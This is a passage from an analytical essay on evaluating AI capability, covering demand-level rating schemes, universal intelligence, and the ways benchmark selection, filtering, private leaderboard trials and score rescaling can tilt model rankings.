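In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the company's contest to fill these gaps and a fifth, in executive functions. It offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16 to design a test and try it on leading models, with the winners due to be announced on June 1. The contest could supply designs for the missing tests, but Burnell and Kelly did not ask entrants for human results. Collecting those from a representative sample is probably the most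 expensive part of the protocol, and percentiles can't be calculated without them. Google DeepMind also builds some of the systems that the framework would rank, so the outside audit is important.

### Rating what each item demands

Testers may not need to write a new test for every ability. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, took 16,108 items from 63 existing tasks and rated how much of each ability an item requires. They call the collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Eleven of its 18 scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person, both of which can also make it hard.

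Each scale has a written rubric with levels from 0 to 5 and above, and three sample items for each level. The levels are roughly logarithmic. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues tie level $l$ to a group of $10^l$ people that would have more than a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly, so level 2 corresponds to 100 people and level 4 to 10,000. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rated the items. Five people also rated a sample of them, and the model's ratings agreed with their consensus about as well as the people agreed with one another.

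To measure a model's ability in natural science, for example, the researchers run it on the items and keep those where no other rating is higher than the natural science rating. This stops a physics question with very hard algebra from counting as a test of physics. They then calculate the model's success rate at each level of natural science demand and fit an S-shaped curve that falls as demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives the model's profile.

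Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) work through this example for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B in the preprint of the paper. The model answered 62% of the 3,785 qualifying items correctly, and its curve crossed 50% at level 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 item would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score of 4.3. This is an advantage over an average score, which depends on the mix of easy and hard items.

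The ratings can also explain results that look contradictory. A small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 13.3% on the harder half, though all three are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues rated the model's quantitative reasoning ability at 4.5 and the demand of a typical GSM8K item at only 2. The harder olympiad problems typically have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, so the profile would predict a sharp drop.

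Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to check whether the 20 benchmarks in the collection measure what their makers say they measure. They required a benchmark to cover a wide range of levels on the abilities it is meant to test and to demand little of other abilities on average. None met both conditions. The questions in MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, differed mainly in how much text the model had to search for the relevant details, so an evaluator who used it as a mathematics test would be measuring something else.

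#### Predicting results on new tasks

If the 18 scales capture what makes items hard, they should help predict which new items a model will get right. For each of 15 models, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor on the item ratings and a measure of how easy each answer was to guess. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen item the model got right above a randomly chosen item it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

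On new items from familiar tasks, the ratings-based predictor averaged 0.84 across the models. A Llama model trained directly on the text of the questions did equally well. According to the preprint, however, training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the ratings-based predictor took four seconds on a laptop. On tasks held out entirely, the ratings-based predictor scored 0.81 and the Llama predictor 0.79. On entirely new benchmarks, the ratings-based predictor fell to 0.75 and the alternatives fell much further. A score of 0.75 is useful, but it means the predictor still ranks a failure above a success a quarter of the time.

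Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the research, reports roughly 88% prediction accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This looks like a misreading. In the preprint, GPT-4o's ranking score is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones, and neither number is the percentage of correct predictions. Any accuracy figure would also need to be compared with 71%, the share of items GPT-4o answered correctly, because predicting success every time would be that accurate.

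In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues report that six of the 18 scales are enough for comparably good predictions, so good predictions do not show that there are 18 separate abilities. The predictor also learns directly from each model's past successes and failures on rated items, so its accuracy is better evidence about the ratings than about the ability profiles.

The main weakness of ADeLe as a general test is that its items still come from whatever benchmarks were available. According to the task list on the project site, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, about a third of the items come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Only around 300 items count towards the ability to understand other people's beliefs and intentions. Evaluators can use the theory to interpret the existing items, but it doesn't provide new ones for abilities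 that the benchmarks barely cover.

The collection also has few items at level 5 or above, and OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models, already answered 84% of the items correctly. To fit the curves, the researchers added an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and gave it half the total weight, so a score above 5 depends partly on that point. The scales have no upper limit, but placing a much stronger model on them with confidence would require harder items.

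### Whether human factors carry over to machines

The theory behind the AGI definition is based on differences between people. Those differences don't show whether the same abilities account for differences between AI systems, and the statistics give some reason to doubt that they do.

Suppose that a score on each of two tests is the sum of a shared ability and a part that is specific to the test. If the shared ability has variance $\sigma_g^2$ across a population, and each specific part has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between the tests is

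$$r = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

With both variances equal to 1, the correlation is 0.5. If a researcher gives the same tests to a group that mixes very weak and very strong systems, so that $\sigma_g^2$ is 9, the correlation rises to 0.9. In a group of closely matched systems, with $\sigma_g^2$ at 0.1, it drops to 0.09. The researcher would find a powerful general factor in the mixed group and almost none in the closely matched one, even though the tests and the way the shared ability affects them are the same in both.

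Groups of AI models are unusual in this way. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that they aren't independent draws from a natural population. Developers build each model to improve on the last, train it on text that overlaps with their rivals', and work towards benchmarks they already know. One factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% in typical human studies. Its share fell in a small sample of later models. Zhou and colleagues mention two earlier studies of language models, months apart. One found three factors and the other found a single factor, which they think is probably because the studies used different samples of models.

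This does not refute the AGI definition, because a list of human abilities is a sensible checklist for checking whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do, whatever pattern the differences between machines follow. The problem comes when an evaluator uses a short test to draw conclusions about a broad ability. A psychologist can learn something about a person's memory by asking them to recall a list of digits because, in people, performance on that test correlates with performance on many others. Evaluators can't assume the same correlation in language models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, although GPT-5 was much better at handling long documents, and Hendrycks and colleagues had to count that improvement under reading.

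Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human cognition may not be relevant to AI and that AI systems may have abilities that people lack. Zhou and colleagues do not rely on human correlations. They count two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one and little of the other. Their list is therefore less dependent on any particular population, but it depends on the researchers' judgement about which tasks are conceivable.

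If there were a settled theory of general ability, the three lists would look much the same. They differ on some large points:

| Ability | AGI definition | Google DeepMind | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | One of ten domains | Outside the ten faculties | No scale |
| Long-term memory | Two of ten domains | Part of one faculty | Scales for knowledge only |
| Understanding other people | Mainly 2 points within reasoning | One of ten faculties | One of 18 scales |
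| Monitoring one's own thinking | No domain | One of ten faculties | Three of 18 scales, with critical thinking |
| Sight and hearing | Two of ten domains | Part of one faculty | No scales, since all items are text |

Burnell and colleagues, for example, leave speed out of the ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they still want evaluators to measure it. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues say that processing speed and working memory are not very informative about AI systems. Those two domains make up a fifth of the AGI definition, and without them GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 62.5%.

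### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, one of the authors of the Google DeepMind framework, had earlier worked on a definition that avoids human psychology altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), he and Marcus Hutter measured an agent by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game. The agent's score is

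$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment with a 10-bit shortest program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 30-bit shortest program has a weight of about one in a billion.

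The list contains every task, which seems to remove the need to choose, but nobody can calculate the score because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness approximated the score by generating random programs in a very small programming language and testing some simple learning algorithms on them. Such a test would reveal little about a modern language model. An environment that included contracts and courts would need an enormous program, so its weight would be practically zero, and legal expertise would barely raise a system's score.

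The value of $K$ also depends on the choice of reference machine, which determines the language the programs are written in. Suppose that game A takes 10 bits on one machine and 30 on another, while game B takes 30 bits on the first and 10 on the second. If only these two games count, the first machine gives an agent that wins only at A a score $2^{20}$ (about a million) times that of an agent that wins only at B. The second machine reverses that ratio. Mathematicians can often ignore the choice of machine because it changes $K$ by no more than a fixed number of bits. But in this formula $K$ is in the exponent, so even a modest fixed difference can reverse the ranking.

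In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, however foolish, there is a reference machine that brings its score as close as one likes to the maximum. On such a machine, the shortest programs produce environments that permanently stop all rewards as soon as an agent departs from what the favoured agent would do. They also showed that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which gets the highest possible score on the machine used to define it, can score close to the minimum on a different machine. They concluded that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

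Requiring a natural machine instead of such a perverse one would not solve the problem, because "natural" has no accepted definition here and even ordinary programming languages differ in which games they make short to write. Dropping the weights would not solve it either. Leike and Hutter proved that when every computable environment is included, no agent can match another in all of them and beat it in some, because there is always an environment that favours the other agent. Ranking agents therefore requires deciding which environments count for more, and in Legg and Hutter's formula that decision is made by choosing the reference machine.

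## How a task list comes to favour particular systems

Leike and Hutter had to contrive a strange reference machine to make a foolish agent score well. In practice, much more ordinary choices can tilt a ranking towards one system, often unintentionally. Most of these choices leave traces that an outsider can check.

### What developers choose to publish

A developer that releases a model decides which results to put in the announcement. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogues every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned in their announcements of 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

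Some of this variety is reasonable, since the dataset includes models that produce images, audio and video, and nobody would expect a developer to report a speech model's score on a mathematics competition. But Baack and colleagues also found that developers describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a test of programming, yet only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others labelled it a reasoning test, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Because developers are so free to choose tests and labels, they can almost always find something their new model leads on.

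Suppose a developer compares its model with an exactly equal rival on 15 independent tests, with no ties. Each test is then a coin toss, and the chance of at least six wins is

$$P(X \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{15}{k} \frac{1}{2^{15}} = 1 - \frac{4{,}944}{32{,}768} \approx 0.85.$$

An announcement that shows six wins and leaves out the nine other tests would be almost no evidence of which model is better, however impressive it looked. Even a weaker model, with a 40% chance of winning each test, would win six or more of all 15 tests about 60% of the time.

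Real tests are not independent, because several may use the same format or software, and whatever helps a model on one will probably help it on the others. Suppose the gaps between the two models' scores follow a normal distribution, and the gaps on any two tests have a correlation of 0.5. Every number of wins from 0 to 15 is then equally likely. The chance of at least six wins falls to 10 in 16, or 0.63, but the chance of at least 12 rises from about 0.02 to 0.25. Correlation therefore makes a lopsided result much more likely to occur by luck, and winning a dozen similar coding tests may be little stronger evidence than winning one.

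To detect selective publication, an outsider needs a longer list of benchmarks to compare with the announcement. One source is the developer's previous announcements. If the developer has dropped a benchmark it reported last time, the new score may be disappointing, or the test may have saturated. An independent evaluator can find out which by running the missing tests. If the model consistently does worse against its rivals on these tests than on the published ones, the developer has probably picked its best results.

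### Filtering out what models already solve

Benchmark builders often make a test harder by removing items that existing models can solve. The result of this model-based filtering depends on which models they use.

In a hypothetical test of 100 items, models A and B each solve 60, including 40 that both solve. If the builder drops everything that A solves, 40 items remain. A scores 0% on them, while B solves 20 of them and scores 50%, though the two were equal on the full test. If the builder drops only the 40 items that both solve, each solves 20 of the remaining 60 and scores 33%.

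The second rule is fair to A and B, but it can still be unfair to other models. Add a model C that also solves 60 items and also has 40 in common with each of the others:

| Number of items | Solved by |
|---|---|
| 20 | A, B and C |
| 20 | A and B only |
| 20 | A and C only |
| 20 | B and C only |
| 20 | None of them |

Dropping the items that both A and B solve removes the first two rows. C solves 40 of the remaining 60 items (67%), twice the score of either A or B, because the builder never dropped an item for being solved by C.

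The hard subset of CritPt v2 follows the second rule, since Artificial Analysis left out only the 30 problems that all seven frontier models had solved. All seven lose the same 30 successes, so the rule shouldn't change their ranking. But a model outside the seven could benefit if it would fail some of the removed problems. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45% on the hard subset, against 61% for Claude Opus 5.5. If Opus was one of the seven and Kimi would fail ten of the removed problems, the gap on all 70 would be about 23 points instead of 16. The company's announcement doesn't name the seven, so readers can't tell which models this might affect. Publishing every model's score on all 70 problems as well would show how much the filter changes the results.

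Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured the effect with archived results from two benchmarks. In these experiments, a panel of models attempts each item, and a rule removes items that too many of them solve. One model's answer affects whether an item stays only when the number of other models that solved it is right at the threshold. In that case, the item stays if the model fails it and is removed if the model solves it. So a model's own answers on the panel can never raise its score, as long as the evaluator scores those same answers.

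Taking part in a panel of eight lowered a model's score by an average of 4.07 points on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and 6.48 points on MMLU. The penalty fell to 0.39 points with a panel of 96 on BigCodeBench and 1.03 points with a panel of 64 on MMLU. When four of the eight panel members came from one line of models, other models from that line scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more mixed panel, even though they had not voted. This last difference is small enough to ignore unless two models are nearly tied.

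One example is MMLU-Pro, which excluded questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were from Meta's Llama-2 line. Li compared how systems ranked on all the original MMLU questions with how they ranked on the ones that were kept, and found 36 pairs of systems whose order clearly reversed. In every pair, the system that fell behind was a descendant of Llama-2. But people also reviewed the questions after the filter, and the published data can't be used to separate the two effects. Among systems that were not descended from the panel's models and scored clearly above chance, the order changed no more than it would on a random subset of the questions.

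Filtering can also concentrate a test's mistakes. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same base as the filter did much worse. Items that human annotators had disagreed about were also more likely to survive. We would expect this, since a good model tends to fail an item whose answer key is wrong, and the filter then keeps that item.

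Li recommends that builders name the panel, state the rule for removing items and keep every model's result on every item. They should also report results for the panel's members and related models separately from those for other models. If the results on the removed items were available too, anyone could rescore the models on the unfiltered test and see which models benefit from the filtering.

### Unequal preparation

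A model can do well on a benchmark because its developer trained it on similar problems, even if it never saw the test itself. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by training every model on the same examples before each test. They used 24 benchmarks that come with separate training examples, and 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each of the 1,464 pairings of model and benchmark, they trained the model separately, kept the version that did best on a validation set, and tested that version.

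The rankings agreed much better afterwards. The researchers measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

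Much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to come from how well each model was prepared for each one. Someone who builds a suite from benchmarks that one developer has prepared its models for will favour those models, perhaps without knowing it.

The scores after training aren't necessarily the right ones to use. They estimate how well a model could do with more training, which matters to a company that plans to train it further, but most customers use a model as it comes. Giving every model the same practice may also hide a real achievement. If a developer has taught its model mathematics in general, and a rival catches up on one benchmark after a few thousand examples, the rival may still be worse at other mathematics. The researchers also left out six benchmarks that behaved oddly in training, for instance because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, and this could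 have made the result look slightly stronger than it is.

Outsiders can use this method only on models they can train, which excludes most leading models. Zhang and colleagues also required at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, and many agent tests have fewer than 100 tasks. An easier check is to write new problems that need the same skill but look different. If a model's lead disappears on them, the model had probably learned the style of the test.

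### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed list of tasks. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into Elo-like ratings. Developers don't choose the prompts, but they can choose which version of a model gets a public rating.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many versions privately and published only the one they preferred. The researchers collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the models' replies about their identity. They traced 27 private models to Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4 and ten to Google, but none to academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, in second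 place. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. They added the version Meta had released for download as a separate entry.

#### How much picking the best version helps

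Suppose that $N$ versions of a model are equally good and each gets $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents. The random error in a version's win rate is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 Elo points, so the error in the rating is about $347/\sqrt{n}$. The highest of the $N$ ratings will exceed the true value by an average of

$$\text{gain} \approx c_N \cdot \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}},$$

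where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions, $c_N$ is about 2.0. The gain is therefore about 22 points with 1,000 votes each, and 13 points with 3,000.

In its reply to the paper, Arena published a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 trials and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation had given much larger but inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary. A separate study, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), resampled 4,676 real contests and found intermediate gains of 32 to 56 points for the best of 27 versions. That is a small sample by the arena's standards, and the gain shrinks as votes accumulate.

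Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. The strategy works because of that noise, since a developer can raise its published rating by publishing only the higher of two noisy ratings.

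When the versions really differ, part of the gain is genuine. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and the company might well have been right to release the second. The operators argue that it is good for a benchmark to help developers find their best model, which is true provided that the public rating comes from votes that were not used to choose the version.

Private trials also give a developer more material to train on. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In another experiment, they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% arena data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on arena prompts can therefore help a lot on similar prompts, though the researchers found little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed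 out that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would have reacted.

#### What an outsider can still work out

Outsiders cannot count a company's private trials, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many there could have been before a published lead stopped being credible. That number depends on how similar the hidden versions are. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their scores rise and fall together, and trying more of them adds little advantage. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

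They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. In 391 of the 394 cases they examined in which one model ranked just above another, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if the developer had tried only one version. One of the other three leads, for third place, would no longer be significant if the developer had tried as few as three versions. So hidden trials matter mostly for the few significant leads, and readers should ignore most differences between neighbouring models anyway.

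#### What Arena changed

LMArena denies that it favoured large companies. It replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. It promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule, under which any model tested anonymously before its release is tagged "preliminary" from September 18, 2025, until it receives enough new votes.

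New votes reduce the effect of selection but may not remove it. If the old votes stay in the calculation, a 13-point gain from 3,000 votes falls to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000.

The policy that Arena (2026) published on April 30 still lets developers test several private versions, see the results in private and withdraw a version. It also confirms that Arena shares conversation data from these trials with the developers. A developer that releases a model early on the arena must confirm in writing that the version tested is identical to the one it will release to the public, which deals with the Llama 4 problem. But Arena has not adopted the main recommendation from Singh and colleagues, which was to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and would let outsiders count the trials instead of guessing.

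### Tests from the companies being ranked

Some developers write the tests they use to rank their own models. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had created, wholly or partly, and then used in announcing one of its models. OpenAI alone featured ten of its own. Companies have good reasons to build tests, since they know where their models fail and can pay experts to write difficult tasks. But a company that writes a test knows its contents while training its next model. It can also shelve a test on which its model does badly without outsiders ever hearing of it.

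Funding raises a similar concern. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath with money from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on the hardest problems, shows how an evaluator can check whether such access helps the funder's models. At the time, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of which were withheld. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had access to. If access had given the model a large advantage, we would expect the opposite pattern. Eight successes are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the result applies only to this model.

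An outsider can roughly check any company's test by comparing its models' rankings on that test with their rankings on independent tests of the same skill. If the models do well on both, they are probably good at the skill. If they lead only on the company's own test, readers should want an explanation.

### Language, tools and effort

The way evaluators run the tasks can also favour some systems. Artificial Analysis describes its Intelligence Index as primarily English and text-based, and measures performance in other languages separately. A model that is excellent in Hindi and average in English will therefore look average on the index.

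Artificial Analysis uses its own agent software, Stirrup, to run every model on several agent tests. This treats the models equally in one sense, but a developer may have trained its model to work with different software, and Stirrup may happen to suit one model better than another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows one way to handle this. The coding leaderboard has a separate entry for GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, so readers can compare the same model in different software. But it would be unfair to compare one model in its maker's software with a rival in generic software and attribute the whole difference to the models.

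Sometimes the evaluator can measure the distortion and correct for it. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from conversations that were already under way. It found that a model had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model made by the same company. Arena added a term to its statistical model to estimate this advantage and remove it from the ratings.

Effort settings, which let users choose how much computation many models use on a task, can matter more than any of these. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 an index score of 58 at maximum effort, where it cost $10.04 per task, and 35 at low effort, where it cost $0.98. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort and cost $1.27 per task. Opus therefore leads by 3 points when every model runs at maximum effort, but Sol leads by about 20 when each is limited to about a dollar per task. A hospital with one difficult case could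 reasonably use the first ranking, and a company with a million routine emails could use the second.

To detect an effect like this, an evaluator can change one condition at a time for all the systems and check whether the ranking changes. An evaluator who lacks the resources to rerun everything can at least repeat the comparison between the top few models.

### When an advantage is deserved

A test that favours a system is biased only when the advantage comes from something other than the ability the test is supposed to measure, such as familiarity with the question format. A company that needs working software should want a test that favours models that write better software. A coding-heavy task list could be a fair guide for that company and still be misleading as a measure of general ability.

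Total scores alone can't show why a new task list changes the gap between systems. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The new version relies more on private tasks, so it may have removed an advantage that open-weight models had gained by training on public ones. In that case the old list was biased and the new one is better. The new tests may also be harder in ways that make real differences show up more clearly in the scores, or they may give more weight to work that the closed models' developers have concentrated on.

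Comparing results on public and private versions of the same test is a useful check. Artificial Analysis has released a public subset of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, calibrated so that models get consistent results on the public and private questions. If a later model does noticeably better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public questions, intentionally or not. If the model trails its rivals equally on both, the gap more likely reflects a difference in knowledge.

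Evaluators can also look for individual questions that favour one family of models by comparing models with the same total score. Li describes research that did this for descendants of Llama and of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In five of six benchmarks, more than a third of the questions showed a large difference between the two families. By sorting unused questions by two features that predicted which family would do better, the researchers could turn a near-tie into a lead of six to eleven points for either family.

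This method finds questions that work differently for the two families, but it doesn't show which of them are unfair. Suppose one family does better on questions involving a lot of arithmetic. Those questions belong in a test of mathematics, but in a test of reading comprehension the evaluator should remove the arithmetic, because the test isn't meant to measure it. Someone has to decide what the test is for, preferably before they know which family would gain.

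## Putting unlike scores on a common range

After choosing tasks, an evaluator has to combine results that come in different units. A quiz yields a percentage, a video game yields points, and head-to-head contests yield an Elo rating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a length of time. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human professional takes to do tasks that the model can complete with 50% probability. METR's tasks ranged from 1 second to 16 hours.

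These scores can't be meaningfully averaged as they stand, because changing the unit of one score can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system P scores 85% on a four-option multiple-choice quiz and 20% on a set of coding tasks, and has a time horizon of 3 hours. System Q scores 70% and 36%, and has a time horizon of 2 hours. With the horizons in hours, both systems average 36. In minutes, P leads by 95 to 75, and in days, Q leads by 35.4 to 35.0.

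Game points have the same problem, since every game has its own way of scoring. Elo ratings don't even have a fixed zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating doesn't change any predictions, because the predicted result of a contest depends only on the difference between the two ratings.

Percentages all run from 0 to 100, but the bottom of the scale means different things on the quiz and the coding tasks. Random guessing would score about 25% on the quiz and about 0% on coding. Averaging only these two percentages, which gives Q 53 and P 52.5, does not correct for this difference.

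### Guessing and faulty questions

The usual remedy is chance correction, which rescales a score so that random guessing counts as zero:

$$s' = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}.$$

Here $s$ is the raw score as a fraction and $c$ is the score expected from guessing. The formula assumes that a system answers a share $k$ of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses blindly at the rest. Its average score is then $k + (1-k)c$, and setting this equal to $s$ and solving for $k$ gives the formula. P's 85% on the quiz becomes 80%, and Q's 70% becomes 60%. The coding scores don't change. P now leads by 50 to 48.

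Epoch AI applies this correction to every benchmark in its Capabilities Index on which guessing would score above zero. An evaluator needs to know $c$ to make the correction. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading the quality of benchmarks, has a criterion for reporting the random-guessing score, and a benchmark gets the full 15 points on that criterion only if it states the score for all of its tasks.

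Real systems sometimes guess after ruling out some of the options. One that always ruled out two of the four and guessed between the others would score 50%. By the formula, it would know a third of the answers, though it might not be sure of any.

A system can also do worse than guessing. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%. Both models lost points for not giving their answers in the required format. Chance correction turns these scores into −13% and −16%. Setting negative scores to zero would give a model at 13% the same score as one at 25%.

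The correction also increases random error. Dividing by 0.75 makes the error in a four-option score a third larger, and dividing by 0.5 doubles the error in a true-or-false score.

The top of the scale can be wrong too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch AI's index, point out that errors in a benchmark can stop scores from ever reaching 100%. If the highest attainable score is $u$, the formula becomes

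$$s' = \frac{s - c}{u - c}.$$

Epoch AI needed to rescale scores from the first version of FrontierMath, which it has since replaced. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in those tiers and removed another five, or 43% in total. If no system could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score was 57%, and dividing by that maximum turns a raw score of 40% into about 70%. For Tier 4, Epoch AI uses an error rate of 40%.

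This may be too generous, because a system can get credit for faulty problems. A badly worded problem can still have the right answer in its key, and a system can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. If a system with a raw score of 40% got credit for a tenth of the faulty problems, it solved 63% of the sound ones, not 70%. A raw score above 57% would be adjusted to more than 100%, which would prove that the system got credit for some faulty problems.

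The correction also multiplies every system's score by the same factor, which assumes that each system would do as well on the repaired problems as on the sound ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a case where this assumption didn't hold. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed faults affecting two problems. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort got both right after the fix. GPT-5 Pro and two other settings of GPT-5.2 got one right, and none of the other models that Epoch AI rechecked got either right. A rough correction is still better than treating 43% of the test as failures in mathematics, but repairing the problems and running the models again is better than either.

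### Rescaling is a choice of weights

Both corrections subtract one number from a score and divide by another. When the evaluator takes an ordinary average, the subtraction can't change who leads, because it takes the same amount from everyone. The division can. P is 15 points ahead on the quiz and Q is 16 points ahead on coding, so P leads overall whenever

$$\frac{15}{w_{\text{quiz}}} > \frac{16}{w_{\text{coding}}},$$

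where $w$ is the width of the range that the evaluator assigns to each test. With raw percentages both widths are 100, and Q leads. Chance correction narrows the quiz's range to 75, so P's advantage there grows to 20 points. The evaluator could have got the same order by leaving the scores alone and giving the quiz a third more weight than coding.

Rescaling two tests can change how much each one influences the overall score, which is easy to miss when an evaluator has announced that they have equal weights. There is a good reason to rescale scores to account for guessing, because scores in the bottom quarter of the range on a four-option test tell us almost nothing about ability. Other ways of choosing the range are harder to defend.

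### Human scores as the yardstick

Researchers who trained programs to play Atari 2600 games in the 2010s had to compare results across games with wildly different scoring. They set random play at zero and a human player's score at one:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{random}}}.$$

A result of 0.5 means that the program scored halfway between random play and the human score. The scale is easy to understand and works for any game with a numerical score. But it has no upper limit, and programs were far better than people at some games.

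*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) looks at results for seven methods on 46 Atari games and notes that a few games, such as Atlantis, dominate the mean because programs score orders of magnitude higher than humans on them. If a program scored 100 times the human level on one game and half the human level on the other 45, its mean would be about 2.7 times the human level, even though people would beat it at every game but one.

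Researchers increasingly reported the median for this reason. The mean and the median ranked the methods differently in the results that Dehghani and colleagues examined. But the median is also flawed because it ignores most of the scores. With 46 games, it depends only on the middle two, so a program's scores on its 22 worst games could drop to zero without changing its median.

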